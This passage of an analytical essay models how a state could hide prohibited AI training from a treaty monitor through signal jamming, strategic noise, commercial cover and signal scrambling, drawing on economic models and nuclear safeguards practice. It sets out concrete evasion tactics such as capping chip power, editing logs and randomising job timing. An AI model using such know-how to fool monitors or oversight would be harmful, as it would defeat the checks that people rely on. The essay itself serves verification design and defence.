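# Signal-jamming and strategic noise in arms control monitoring, applied to hidden AI training

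## What a treaty monitor sees and how a state can corrupt it

In economics, signal jamming is a hidden, costly action that shifts what an observer sees in order to change what the observer concludes. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) applies the term to a firm that interferes with what a new competitor can learn from the competitor's own profits. Arms control monitoring is open to similar interference. Inspectors usually have to infer whether a state has broken a treaty, because they seldom catch it in the act. They rely on traces such as records, seals, satellite images and meter readings, which the state can often tamper with.

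### The reference case

Two rival states sign a treaty that bans undeclared AI training runs above a set amount of computing. Commercial training below that amount and inference (running finished models for users) stay legal. A monitor, which may be the other state or a joint inspectorate, must judge whether anyone is cheating. The violator is a state that trains a prohibited model or is deciding whether to.

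Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical weights until the model does well on a large body of data. A big training run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Inference uses the weights without changing them and can run on the same chips. Compute is the amount of calculation either job takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses "data center" for a physical space that houses compute. Each one holds one or more clusters of linked chips. A declared data centre is one that its operator has reported to the monitor.

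*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify a compute threshold, and their outright bans on training start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The published text closest to the reference case is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft is for a coalition led by the United States and China. It prohibits all training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs or existing AI services. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

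The thousandfold spread matters for monitoring because a monitor enforcing the lower limit has to notice a small job that may be over within two weeks. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers in this field use as a unit, performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, while 100,000 would take nearly four months to reach 10^27.

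A violator can train in a cluster unknown to the monitor or in a known one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. The reference case is the second, with the prohibited run in a declared cluster among ordinary commercial work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. That conclusion has the merit of resting on pessimistic technical and political assumptions, but it concerns what states could build, not how a violator would respond to the finished system.

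### Signals, beliefs and false alarms

A signal is anything the monitor observes that depends partly on the hidden activity and partly on chance. *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (2021) restates the hidden-action model that the economist Bengt Holmström introduced in 1979. In that model, an observer sees only an outcome x = x(a, θ), where a is an action the observer cannot see and θ is chance. For a cluster, a is the job running on the chips, x might be the power reading, and θ is everything else that affects the reading, such as a cooling fault or a rush of customers. The monitor cannot tell from one reading which of these caused it.

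So the monitor deals in probabilities. Its prior belief is the probability it gives to a violation before looking at the signal, and its posterior belief is the probability afterwards. Two properties of the alarm connect them. The detection rate is the share of real violations that trigger it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that do. Write p for the prior, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm is right:

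d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 declared clusters and 5 of them are violating. (Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so 1,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude.) The alarm has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it goes off for 4.5 of the 5 violators and about 10 of the 995 compliant clusters. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a cluster is violating from 0.5% to about 31% (4.5 of 14.5 alarms), which means the accused cluster is still more likely innocent than guilty. If a cluster sets off no alarm, the probability that it is violating falls to about 1 in 2,000.

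The rates are realistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, lists 20%, 50% and 90% as its common target detection probabilities when inspectors sample nuclear material, and says it generally sets the false-alarm probability to a small value such as 1%. Actual detection can fall short of the target because a measurement may miss a defect in a sampled item. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed values for both probabilities in 1977, as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

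If 5 in 1,000 of those monitored are violators, a monitor that detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent will be right in about 31% of its alarms. Lowering the detection rate to 50% would reduce that share to 20%, and lowering it to 20% would reduce it to 9%. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 33%, because most alarms would still come from the innocent. Keeping detection at 90% but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%.

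An alarm at these odds is a reason to look again. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification, through focused investigation, to a temporary shutdown of the suspect clusters. Ten innocent operators would have to go through the early steps, which would place some burden on them and do some harm to the treaty's standing.

### Three ways to corrupt the inference

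A violator can spoil this reasoning by shifting the signal, adding noise to it, or mixing the prohibited activity with permitted activity that looks alike.

Shifting is signal jamming in the strict sense. For example, the violator might cap the power its chips draw during the prohibited run, or edit a log so that training looks like customer traffic. Nuclear inspectors know this tactic well. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies and "MUF tuners", unverified bookkeeping entries (for waste, for instance) that a state can use to set its "material unaccounted for" (MUF) to any value it likes.

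Strategic noise makes the signal more variable without pushing it in a particular direction. The violator starts and stops jobs at random, or varies their size, so that readings scatter more widely and the monitor learns less from each one. None of the IAEA's examples of concealment is noise added on purpose. The closest is diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF), where the state removes material and relies on existing measurement error to mask the loss.

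With commercial cover, the violator trains among permitted jobs whose traces resemble training. The monitor's readings are accurate, but the monitor cannot tell which job produced them. A nuclear counterpart is a safeguarded reactor whose operator irradiates undeclared uranium targets to make plutonium while the reactor runs as declared.

Shift, noise and cover do different damage, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. A monitor takes readings at 1,000 clusters, five of which are running prohibited training. Readings at compliant clusters follow a bell curve, and prohibited training raises the average by 3.6 standard deviations, just enough for a single alarm level to give 90% detection and 1% false alarms. In the shift case, the violator lowers the readings at its five guilty clusters by one standard deviation. In the noise case, it doubles the spread of readings at all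 1,000 clusters. In the cover case, 50 of the compliant clusters run legal work that produces exactly the same readings as prohibited training.

| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Shift | 61% | 1% | 3.1 | 10 | 23% |
| Noise, same alarm level | 74% | 12% | 3.7 | 122 | 3% |
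| Noise, alarm level raised | 30% | 1% | 1.5 | 10 | 13% |
| Cover, same alarm level | 90% | 5.5% | 4.5 | 54 | 8% |
| Cover, alarm level raised | 20% | 1% | 1.0 | 10 | 9% |

The size chosen for each method is arbitrary, so the table cannot rank the methods, but it does show how each one affects the monitor. A shift reduces detections without adding false alarms. Noise forces the monitor to choose between many false alarms and a much less sensitive test. Cover leaves the monitor with 55 clusters that look the same, 5 of them guilty, so no alarm level can make much more than 1 in 11 alarms correct.

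Each kind of corruption also requires a different remedy. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which shrinks towards zero as inspectors average more measurements, from systematic error, which stays constant through a series of measurements and cannot be reduced by repetition. Strategic noise behaves like random error if each reading gets a new, independent disturbance, and averaging four such readings would undo the doubled spread in the table. A clever violator would therefore hold one random setting for a month at a time, so that each new reading repeats the same disturbance. A shift is present in every reading, so averaging cannot remove it. Averaging still helps the monitor detect any remaining difference between violation and compliance, but if the shift removes that difference completely, more readings will not help. Neither averaging nor better calibration helps against cover, because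 there is no error to remove. The monitor needs a different signal that distinguishes training from the permitted work.

A monitor often cannot tell which of these it faces, or whether it faces any. Baker and colleagues note that checks based on sampling and approximation may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, and that technical anomalies can have legitimate explanations.

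Signal jamming differs from ordinary signalling, in which a party reveals its own type (a private characteristic, such as being a state that means to comply) through acts that others can see. A state that invites extra inspectors into its data centres is signalling, provided a violator would find the invitation too dangerous to copy. Signalling works only if the monitor sees the act, whereas jamming has to stay hidden, because a monitor that knew about a power cap could add the missing power back to its reading. Fudenberg and Tirole drew a related contrast for firms. In their model the predator's characteristics are common knowledge, so it gains nothing by advertising them and instead interferes with what the entrant is trying to learn.

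The other is non-disclosure, where the state withholds evidence without distorting it, either by refusing entry to a building or by not declaring it at all. The monitor can see a refusal and hold it against the state; Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice can presume a violation from a lack of cooperation. An undeclared building is harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is deliberately hiding them, while 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. An undeclared building leaves the monitor without evidence, but corrupted evidence is worse in one respect, because the monitor believes it has properly checked the site.

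### What each side expects of the other

The base-rate example treated the five violators as fixed. But states consider the monitoring when they decide whether to cheat, and the monitor sets its alarm level according to how it expects them to cheat. If the monitor works out that violators shift their readings down by one standard deviation, it can lower the alarm level by the same amount and recover its 90% detection rate, though this raises false alarms from 10 to about 92. A violator that foresees the lower alarm level may shift its readings further or decide that cheating is no longer worthwhile.

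When such reasoning settles, the result is what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can for itself given a correct expectation of the other side's plan. A monitor in equilibrium may know exactly how violators doctor their readings and still not know which clusters are theirs. An equilibrium need not be calm or good, and it can include a great deal of cheating.

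This idea already appears informally in the verification literature. Baker and colleagues sort the available checks into six layers, ranging from features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. They observe that a state trying to avoid detection will attack whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. The regime is then roughly as good as its weakest part. A monitor that expects this will move effort to the weak point, as far as its budget allows, and the violator will look for another.

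The same set-up can also lead to different equilibria. In a model by Rasmusen (1997), an established firm knows how big its market is and can manipulate the profits that a potential rival observes. Sometimes the rival cannot tell a large market from a small one (a pooling equilibrium), and sometimes it can infer the size from the profits (a separating equilibrium). Which happens depends on the rewards of monopoly and on how likely a large market was to begin with. Firms are not states, but the lesson probably carries over to treaty monitoring. How much a monitor can learn from a power reading may depend on the meter, on what a violator stands to gain, and on how suspicious the monitor already was.

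Successful deterrence can make an alarm record look worse. If better monitoring deters four of the five violators, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the alarm now flags 0.9 true cases and 10 false ones. It is right about 8% of the time, down from 31%. A critic could cite that figure as proof that the monitors are wasting their time, even though the treaty is working better than before.

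What follows examines how much monitoring the models call for, given that inspections cost money, expose secrets and trouble innocent operators. It also examines how much cheating the models predict once both sides have adjusted to each other. Nuclear practice offers no ready figure for that amount. The IAEA expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect cheating, but describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

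## Theory: biasing the monitor's signal

A state that biases a monitor's signal must account for the monitor expecting it to do so. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s for firms, managers and stock markets, and found that such biasing, called signal-jamming, can continue even when it deceives nobody on average. That result carries over to arms control if penalties rise steadily with the monitor's estimate, but it needs substantial revision if the treaty punishes only estimates above a fixed threshold.

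### Firms, managers and shareholders

*Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) summarises Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which an entrant does not know its own fixed cost and tries to infer it from its first profits. Those profits also depend on how hard the established firm competes, which the entrant cannot see. The established firm can therefore cut its prices and hope the entrant will blame high costs for its poor results and leave. Other theories of predatory pricing had to explain why a victim would believe the threat to keep prices low, but signal jamming needs no threat because the victim cannot tell whether anyone is preying on it.

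Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982, applies similar reasoning to careers. Nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Employers see the manager's output, which is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and pay a wage equal to the output they expect next. They cannot see effort, so the manager works harder to look more able. Employers foresee this and subtract the expected effort before they judge ability. On average the manager gains no reputation, but has to keep up the effort because employers would interpret lower output as lower ability. Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, sets out this step in full and corrects several formulas, but the qualitative results do not change.

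In Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the observer is the stock market. A company's earnings have a permanent part and a temporary part, and neither managers nor investors can see them separately. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by skimping on service to clients, and investors cannot see how much they do this. Managers who expect to sell some shares soon, or who fear a takeover, want a high share price now. Investors allow for the inflation, so the price is right on average, but they would still discount the earnings of a company that stopped inflating them. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer that managers didn't inflate earnings and investors took them at face value, but managers would then have a reason to inflate them.

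The waste can be large. Suppose that managers will sell 5% of their shares, the discount rate is 10%, and investors change their forecast of future earnings by half of any surprise in current earnings. With these invented inputs, Stein's formula implies that managers would give up investments that would return as much as 45% a year.

Stein's evidence that managers distort their earnings is weaker than his theory. He cites a survey of about 500 American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The survey suggests that managers differ in how much they care about the observer's opinion, but it does not show that those who care more distort their earnings. Stein warns that company accounts are a poor source of proof, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts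 record clearly. Anyone who searches a treaty monitor's records for jamming will probably have the same problem.

### The same model for a treaty

Let θ be the size of a state's hidden training programme, in units of 10,000 chips. The monitor starts with a prior belief about θ, a bell curve with mean m and variance var(θ). It then receives a signal:

s = θ − a + ε

Here a is concealment, the amount by which the state makes its programme look smaller, and ε is random error with mean zero and variance var(ε). Concealment costs the state ca²/2, in billions of dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. The state also loses k for every unit in the monitor's estimate, through sanctions, lost trade or a rival's countermeasures. The monitor cannot see a and wants its estimate to be as accurate as possible.

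Suppose the monitor expects concealment of A. It adds A back to the signal and takes a weighted average of the result and its prior mean:

estimate = m + λ(s + A − m), where λ = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(ε))

The signal weight λ is how far the estimate moves when the signal moves by one unit. It is near 1 if the error is small compared with the monitor's initial uncertainty, and near 0 if the error is comparatively large.

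One more unit of concealment lowers the estimate by λ and so saves the state kλ. The extra cost of that unit is ca. The state therefore adds concealment until ca equals kλ, which gives:

a* = kλ/c

A monitor that knows k, c and λ can do the same calculation. In equilibrium, it therefore expects a* and corrects for it by adding back exactly the amount by which the state lowered the signal.

For example, let var(θ) = 1, var(ε) = 1, k = 2 and c = 1. The signal weight is then 0.5, so the state conceals one unit (10,000 chips) at a cost of $0.5 billion. Suppose the monitor's prior mean is 5 and the true programme is 7. The average reading is 6. The monitor adds back 1 to get 7, averages that with its prior mean of 5, and estimates 6. The average estimate would also have been 6 if the state had concealed nothing and the monitor had known it, so the state spent $0.5 billion without lowering the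 estimate.

But the state cannot stop concealing without losing money. If it stopped, the average reading would rise to 7, the monitor would still add back 1, and the estimate would be 6.5. The extra half unit would cost the state $1 billion, twice what it saved on concealment. It also wouldn't help for the monitor to announce that it trusted the state and would no longer correct the readings, because one unit of concealment would then lower the estimate by half a unit, and the state would gain $1 billion by spending $0.5 billion.

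The state would be better off if it could not jam and the monitor knew that. A tamper-proof meter would save it $0.5 billion and leave the average estimate unchanged. In this model, that is true even for a state with a large programme, so willingness to accept such meters is weak evidence of innocence.

Jamming does not fool the monitor on average, but a state with an unusually large programme does benefit from noise in the signal. In the example, the monitor estimates a programme of 7 at only 6 because random error makes it rely partly on its prior. It would overestimate a programme of 3 by the same amount, so the errors cancel across programmes of all sizes.

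The claim also requires the monitor to know what concealment costs the state and what the state gains by it. If the monitor misjudged these and expected concealment of 0.6 when the true figure was 1, its average estimate would be 0.2 too low. More readings with the same distortion would push the error towards 0.4, because the monitor would give more weight to its wrongly corrected readings and less to its prior.

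### Better sensors attract more jamming

Concealment is proportional to the weight the monitor puts on a signal, so anything that makes the monitor rely more on a signal also increases the incentive to corrupt it. The table holds var(θ) = 1, k = 2 and c = 1 fixed and varies only the error in the readings. The last column gives the variance of the monitor's belief after it sees the signal.

| Error variance | Signal weight | Concealment | Cost to the state | Remaining variance |
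|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

Cutting the error variance from 3 to 1 doubles the jamming and quadruples what the state spends on it. Stein makes the same point about companies. A young biotechnology firm's current earnings reveal little about its future, so its managers have little reason to inflate them, while managers of a mature business have more reason to do so.

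The better sensor still helps the monitor, even though it leads to more jamming. It cuts the monitor's remaining variance from 0.75 to 0.5, and the additional jamming doesn't reduce that gain, because the monitor correctly expects the amount and can add it back. But a rise in tampering after an upgrade would be poor evidence that the upgrade had failed, since in the model tampering rises even when the new sensor works as intended.

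The state bears the burden of jamming, which may not trouble the treaty's designers if the state is cheating. But the formula for a* does not contain θ, so a state with a tiny programme conceals as much as one with a huge programme, as long as both lose k for each unit in the estimate. Taken literally, the model implies that compliant states jam too, perhaps by running their chips slowly during legal work to avoid suspicion. Better sensors would increase that burden.

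The effect on the monitor also depends on what the state gives up to hide its training. Holmström finds that career motives can be beneficial or detrimental, since they may push a manager towards work that the employer values or away from it. Likewise, a state that hides training by running its chips at 80% of full speed stretches a 100-day run to 125 days, which gives the monitor more time to find it. Paying someone to edit the logs gives the monitor no extra time.

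The weight the monitor puts on the signal also depends on what else it knows. The greater its prior uncertainty, the more it relies on the signal, so the model predicts more jamming by a new signatory with an obscure AI industry than by a state whose programme the monitor has followed for years. Improving a vulnerable sensor increases tampering with it, but adding an independent sensor that the state cannot touch reduces that tampering, because the monitor then relies less on the original. In the case with error variance 1, adding an independent sensor of equal quality lowers the weight on the original from 0.5 to one third, and concealment falls from 1 to about 0.67.

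### An all-or-nothing sanction

In the classic models, the jammer does not know the hidden quantity. Fudenberg and Tirole's incumbent does not know how profitable the entrant will be, Holmström's manager does not know their own ability, and Stein's managers cannot separate lasting from temporary earnings. A state training a prohibited model, however, knows roughly how large its programme is.

In the linear version, a state that knows its programme's size chooses the same level of concealment as one that does not, because the gain from another unit of concealment, kλ, and its cost, ca, do not depend on θ. This holds only because the penalty is proportional to the monitor's estimate. Many treaty penalties would not be proportional. A monitor may take no action until a reading crosses an alarm level, and then impose the same sanction however far the reading exceeds it.

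Under such a rule, concealment benefits the state only if it prevents an alarm. If the sanction imposes a loss of L, the gain from one more small unit of concealment is L times the probability density of the reading at the alarm level. This is roughly L times the chance that the reading is close enough to the alarm level for the extra concealment to bring it below. That chance is high if the programme would normally produce a reading near the alarm level and very low if it would produce one far away. Knowing θ is now valuable because the state can use it to judge whether concealment is worth the money.

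The next table shows the best choice for states that know their own programmes when L = 2, c = 1 and the alarm level is fixed. Programme sizes are relative to the alarm level, so without concealment a state at +1 would produce an average reading one unit above that level.

| Programme size relative to alarm level | Concealment, error variance 1 | Concealment, error variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
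| 0 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| +1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| +2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| +3 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

With error variance 1, a state one unit above the level conceals more than five times as much as a state two units above it. The larger violator is so likely to trip the alarm that hiding is mostly useless. The monitor can no longer correct for concealment by adding back a single amount, because the right correction depends on the programme size it is trying to estimate. Concealment now also makes detection less likely, cutting the chance of an alarm for the state at +1 from 84% to 59%.

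The prediction that better sensors attract more jamming is no longer general either. It holds for programmes near the alarm level but reverses for those well above it. Raising the error variance from 1 to 4 cuts concealment by 40% for the state exactly at the alarm level but nearly doubles it for the state two units above, because a noisier signal gives a large programme some chance of escaping detection.

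### When the violator can pass for a compliant state

In Rasmusen's model, an established firm knows whether its market is large enough for two firms, and a rival watches the firm's revenue to decide whether to enter. Only a large market can produce the highest level of revenue and only a small market the lowest, but either can produce a middle level. If the market is large, the firm may hold its revenue down to the middle level to keep the rival out.

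In the treaty case, a "large market" corresponds to a hidden programme, and "entry" to a challenge by the monitor, such as a demand for an intrusive inspection. The high reading reveals the programme, the middle reading looks like ordinary commerce, and the low reading is one that no violator could produce, perhaps because the data centre is almost idle.

A violator does not hide if a challenge would do it little harm. Once the harm exceeds the cost of hiding, and violations are rare enough that the monitor would not challenge an average state, the result is pooling. Violators and compliant states all produce the middle reading, and the monitor challenges none of them.

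Pooling fails when violations are common. If the monitor knew that every violator was hiding, it would start to challenge middle readings. But if no violator hid, a middle reading would prove innocence, so violators would want to produce one. As a result, violators hide some of the time, and the monitor challenges some of the middle readings. Rasmusen's rival likewise sometimes enters a market that really is small, which hurts both firms. In a treaty, the equivalent is an intrusive inspection of an innocent state.

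At still higher stakes, the states may separate if compliant ones can prove their innocence without losing too much business. A compliant state then deliberately produces the low reading, giving up legal business to show that it is not hiding anything. Rasmusen describes this as signalling that one is not signal jamming. It is possible only if there is a reading that a violator cannot imitate. Otherwise, mixing replaces separation. A treaty that gave compliant states a cheap and reliable way to prove their innocence would therefore spare them the lost business and many needless inspections.

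Suppose that in Rasmusen's model the three revenue levels are 3, 4 and 6, running costs are 5, and a firm that has the market to itself earns M times these revenues. The formulas then imply that the firm does not jam if M is below 1.5. If M is above 1.5 and no more than half of all markets are large, there is pooling. If 80% are large and M is 2, a firm in a large market hides a quarter of the time, and the rival enters after a third of the middle readings. If 80% are large and M is above 2.4, firms in small markets cut revenue to the lowest level to prove that their markets are small. The 1.5 threshold follows the proof in the circulated text, an unfinished draft whose discussion gives a different condition for no jamming.

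Applied roughly to the reference case, the same reasoning suggests that hiding works best under a treaty that most states obey. Suppose a monitor challenges a cluster only if it believes the probability of a violation is above 20%. If 5 in 1,000 clusters are violating, as in the earlier example, the outcome is pooling, and every violator that has the means to look ordinary does so and goes unchallenged. If half were violating, violators would hide only a quarter of the time, because hiding more often would make ordinary readings suspicious enough to challenge.

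That conclusion depends on perfect imitation, since the readings in Rasmusen's model contain no random error. He contrasts it with a 1983 model by Steven Matthews and Leonard Mirman, in which noise affects the market price, firms in larger markets still charge more, and the rival enters if the price passes a threshold. In the table for the all-or-nothing sanction, larger programmes likewise produce higher readings on average, even though the states near the alarm level conceal most. Real power readings are noisy, and a violator's ability to imitate commercial work is probably limited, so data centres may fall between the two models.

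Jamming and signalling can do harm before the game starts, even when the observer learns the truth. Roberts (1986) studies a predator with private information about market conditions. In a separating equilibrium, its low prices drive out no more rivals than full information would, but firms that expect those prices may never enter. A treaty could similarly lose members if compliant states expected to give up a lot of legal business to prove their innocence.

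### Jamming over many rounds

Monitoring goes on for years, and each reading affects how the monitor interprets later ones. In Holmström's model, if ability never changes, employers gradually learn it and give less weight to each new result, so the manager has less and less reason to impress them. Suppose a single reading is as informative as the monitor's prior belief, and the state values each period at 90% of the one before. By Heinsalu's corrected formula, a unit of jamming in the first period then shifts later estimates by a discounted total of 1.56 units, while a unit in the tenth period shifts them by only 0.53. A state hiding a programme of constant size would therefore do most of its jamming early.

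If ability keeps changing, old readings go out of date and the incentive settles at a steady level. A programme that grows or moves between clusters would have the same effect, so jamming would continue for as long as the programme did. Heinsalu adds a condition that Holmström left out, which is that effort fades to nothing only if even a small amount of it is burdensome at the margin. A state that can conceal a little without any burden will keep doing so, however little attention the monitor gives.

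Some methods of concealment create a need for more concealment later. Stein's managers inflate this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, which lowers next year's natural result, so they must inflate again to hide the drop. Similarly, a state that postpones computing to keep this month's power reading low must do the work later, when it will raise another reading. The state can keep postponing by lengthening the training run, but a deadline would limit how much it could postpone.

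*Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain* (Taub 2023) models the harder case in which both sides keep learning and jamming. Two firms each see some changes in demand that the other cannot, and each tries to infer what the other knows from a noisy price. Both produce too much in response to changes that everyone can see. They also time this response to match their response to private information, so that the rival cannot separate the two. This makes output far more persistent than it would be under full information. A violator using this tactic would run its legal computing in the same long, steady stretches as training. The monitor would then have to correct for a changed pattern over time as well as a lower average, so subtracting a constant would not be enough.

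## Theory: adding noise when concealment ability is unknown

The monitor in the models above can correct for concealment because it knows how hard it is for a state to hide activity, and so how much hiding to expect. In practice it may not know this. One state may own its power companies and have engineers it trusts to doctor a log, while another would have to bribe people and risk a leak. If these differences are secret, the monitor can correct for the average amount of concealment but not for the amount a particular state has chosen, and the gap between the two acts as noise.

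Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a general form of this problem in *Muddled Information*. Each agent in their model has a natural action, which it would take if it had no incentive to impress an observer, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can push the action higher. The observer sees only the final action and cannot tell how much of it is natural. As the incentive to impress grows, the observer learns more from the action about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

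Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that an observer can still learn everything despite manipulation if agents differ in only one hidden trait and those with more of it find high actions easier. Each type then chooses a different action, so the observer can infer the type from the action. If agents differ in two hidden traits and the observer has only one reading, the observer can't infer the type because many combinations of traits produce the same reading.

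### Cheap and expensive concealment

Letting the concealment cost c differ between states is the only change the previous section's linear model needs to show this. As before, θ is the size of the hidden programme in units of 10,000 chips, and a state loses k for every unit in the monitor's estimate. Let g = 1/c, so that a state with a higher g can hide more easily. θ and g are unrelated and each has variance 1. The meter has no random error.

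A state still conceals until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which means it hides kλg units, where λ is the signal weight. The reading is therefore:

s = θ − kλg

The monitor adds back the average concealment. The part it cannot correct has variance k²λ², so the best weight to put on the reading is 1/(1 + k²λ²). In equilibrium this must equal the weight that states expected when they chose how much to hide:

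λ(1 + k²λ²) = 1

If k = 2, the solution is λ = 0.5, and each state hides exactly g units. Suppose g averages 2 and the monitor's prior mean for θ is 5. A state with a programme of 7 and a g of 3 produces a reading of 4, as does a state with a programme of 5 and a g of 1. The monitor adds back 2, averages the result with its prior, and estimates 5.5 for both. It cannot tell the two states apart, even though it is right about how much states hide on average and its meter has no error.

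The next table shows the effect of raising the stakes. Before any reading, the monitor's belief about θ has a variance of 1. The "noisy meter" has an error variance of 1, and the last column assumes that the monitor knows each state's g.

| Stakes (k) | Signal weight, perfect meter | Remaining variance, perfect meter | Remaining variance, noisy meter | Remaining variance, noisy meter, g known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
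| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the earlier model, raising the stakes, k, made states hide more but left the meter as informative as before. Here, raising k makes the same meter less informative. The monitor therefore relies on it less, which discourages some concealment, but not enough to restore the lost information. At k = 4, even a perfect reading accounts for only 34% of the variation in programme size, because 66% of the variation in the reading comes from differences in concealment ability.

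This weakens the case for better sensors. At k = 1, replacing the noisy meter with a perfect one cuts the remaining variance from 0.55 to 0.32, while learning each state's g cuts it only to 0.50. At k = 4, the perfect meter cuts it only from 0.71 to 0.66, and the monitor would do better to find out how each state hides things. It might do this by recruiting a defector from the concealment effort instead of buying more power meters.

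This is also a problem for anyone who wants heavy penalties, since a heavier penalty means a higher k. But the model only covers how well a monitor can measure cheating. It takes the size of every programme as given, so it leaves out the violators that a heavier penalty would deter.

Frankel and Kartik also conclude that showing an agent's actions to additional observers can leave existing observers less well informed. If a treaty body shared its readings with a second rival whose reaction mattered as much to the inspected state as the first rival's, k might double from 2 to 4. The original monitor's remaining variance would then rise from 0.50 to 0.66, even though its equipment had not changed.

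So far g and θ have been unrelated, which probably makes the monitor's task look easier than it is. A state planning a large prohibited programme has more reason to build up its ability to hide one. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a general formula for the weight that allows for such a correlation. With k = 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between programme size and concealment ability, the weight stays at 0.5 but the remaining variance rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If k were 4 and the monitor took readings at face value, with a weight of 1, the best concealers would hide so much that larger programmes would produce lower readings on average.

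A monitor could limit the damage by binding itself in advance to under-react to the data, but that is a question about alarm rules.

### A violator that can scramble the signal

The noise in that model is a by-product of every state trying to push its reading down when the monitor doesn't know how well each state can conceal. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) studies a violator that adds noise on purpose. The motivating example is secret weapons programmes. The two players are an "Underminer", who may secretly take a harmful step, and a "Retaliator", who may strike back. In the reference case these are the state and the monitor, assuming that the monitor can also punish.

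The state chooses whether to cheat. The monitor receives a signal and chooses whether to punish, and punishment removes whatever the state gained by cheating. Each side's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. The middle outcomes are worth w and r, with w greater than r. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the state and the monitor. The numbers in brackets are invented for the worked example below.

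| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State w1 (0.6), monitor 1 | State r1 (0.2), monitor r2 (0.5) |
| State cheats | State 1, monitor 0 | State 0, monitor w2 (0.75) |

The monitor's intelligence is right with probability α, whatever the state has chosen. An accuracy of 0.9 therefore means a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. With probability β, the state has a disruption technology that turns the signal into a coin toss. The state knows whether it has the technology, but the monitor knows only β.

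A state with the scrambling technology uses it only when it cheats, because scrambling cuts a violator's chance of setting off the alarm from α to one half but would raise a compliant state's chance from 1 − α to one half.

The equilibrium depends on how accurate the intelligence is and how likely disruption is. Ma and colleagues divide the possibilities into five regions:

| Accuracy (α) | Chance of disruption (β) | Monitor | State that can disrupt | State that cannot |
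|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | Middling | Punishes after every alarm and at no other time | Always cheats | Never cheats |
| High | Low | Punishes after some alarms | Always cheats | Sometimes cheats |
| High | High | Punishes after more of the alarms | Sometimes cheats | Never cheats |
| Low | Low | Punishes after every alarm and sometimes without one | Always cheats | Sometimes cheats |
| Low | High | Punishes after every alarm and more often without one | Sometimes cheats | Never cheats |

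Only the two high-accuracy rows remain if a state would gain less from cheating unpunished than it would lose from cheating and being punished (1 − w1 < r1).

According to Proposition 2, a monitor with more accurate intelligence punishes less readily, while a monitor that thinks disruption is more likely punishes more readily, and each type of state then cheats the same amount or less. According to Proposition 3, greater accuracy raises both sides' payoffs, except in the middling region, where it doesn't affect the payoff of a state that can disrupt. A higher β lowers everyone's payoff or leaves it unchanged.

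### What disruption does to the amount of cheating

The following example uses the formulas in the appendix to Ma and colleagues' paper, with the payoffs in brackets above and α = 0.9. The monitor gains by punishing only if it believes the chance of cheating is above 40%. At exactly 40%, punishing is worth 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as holding back.

Without disruption, if the monitor punished after every alarm, no state would cheat, so every alarm would be false and punishing would be a mistake. If it never punished, every state would cheat. In equilibrium, it therefore punishes after 47% of alarms, which leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state cheats 6.9% of the time, so exactly 40% of alarms are correct.

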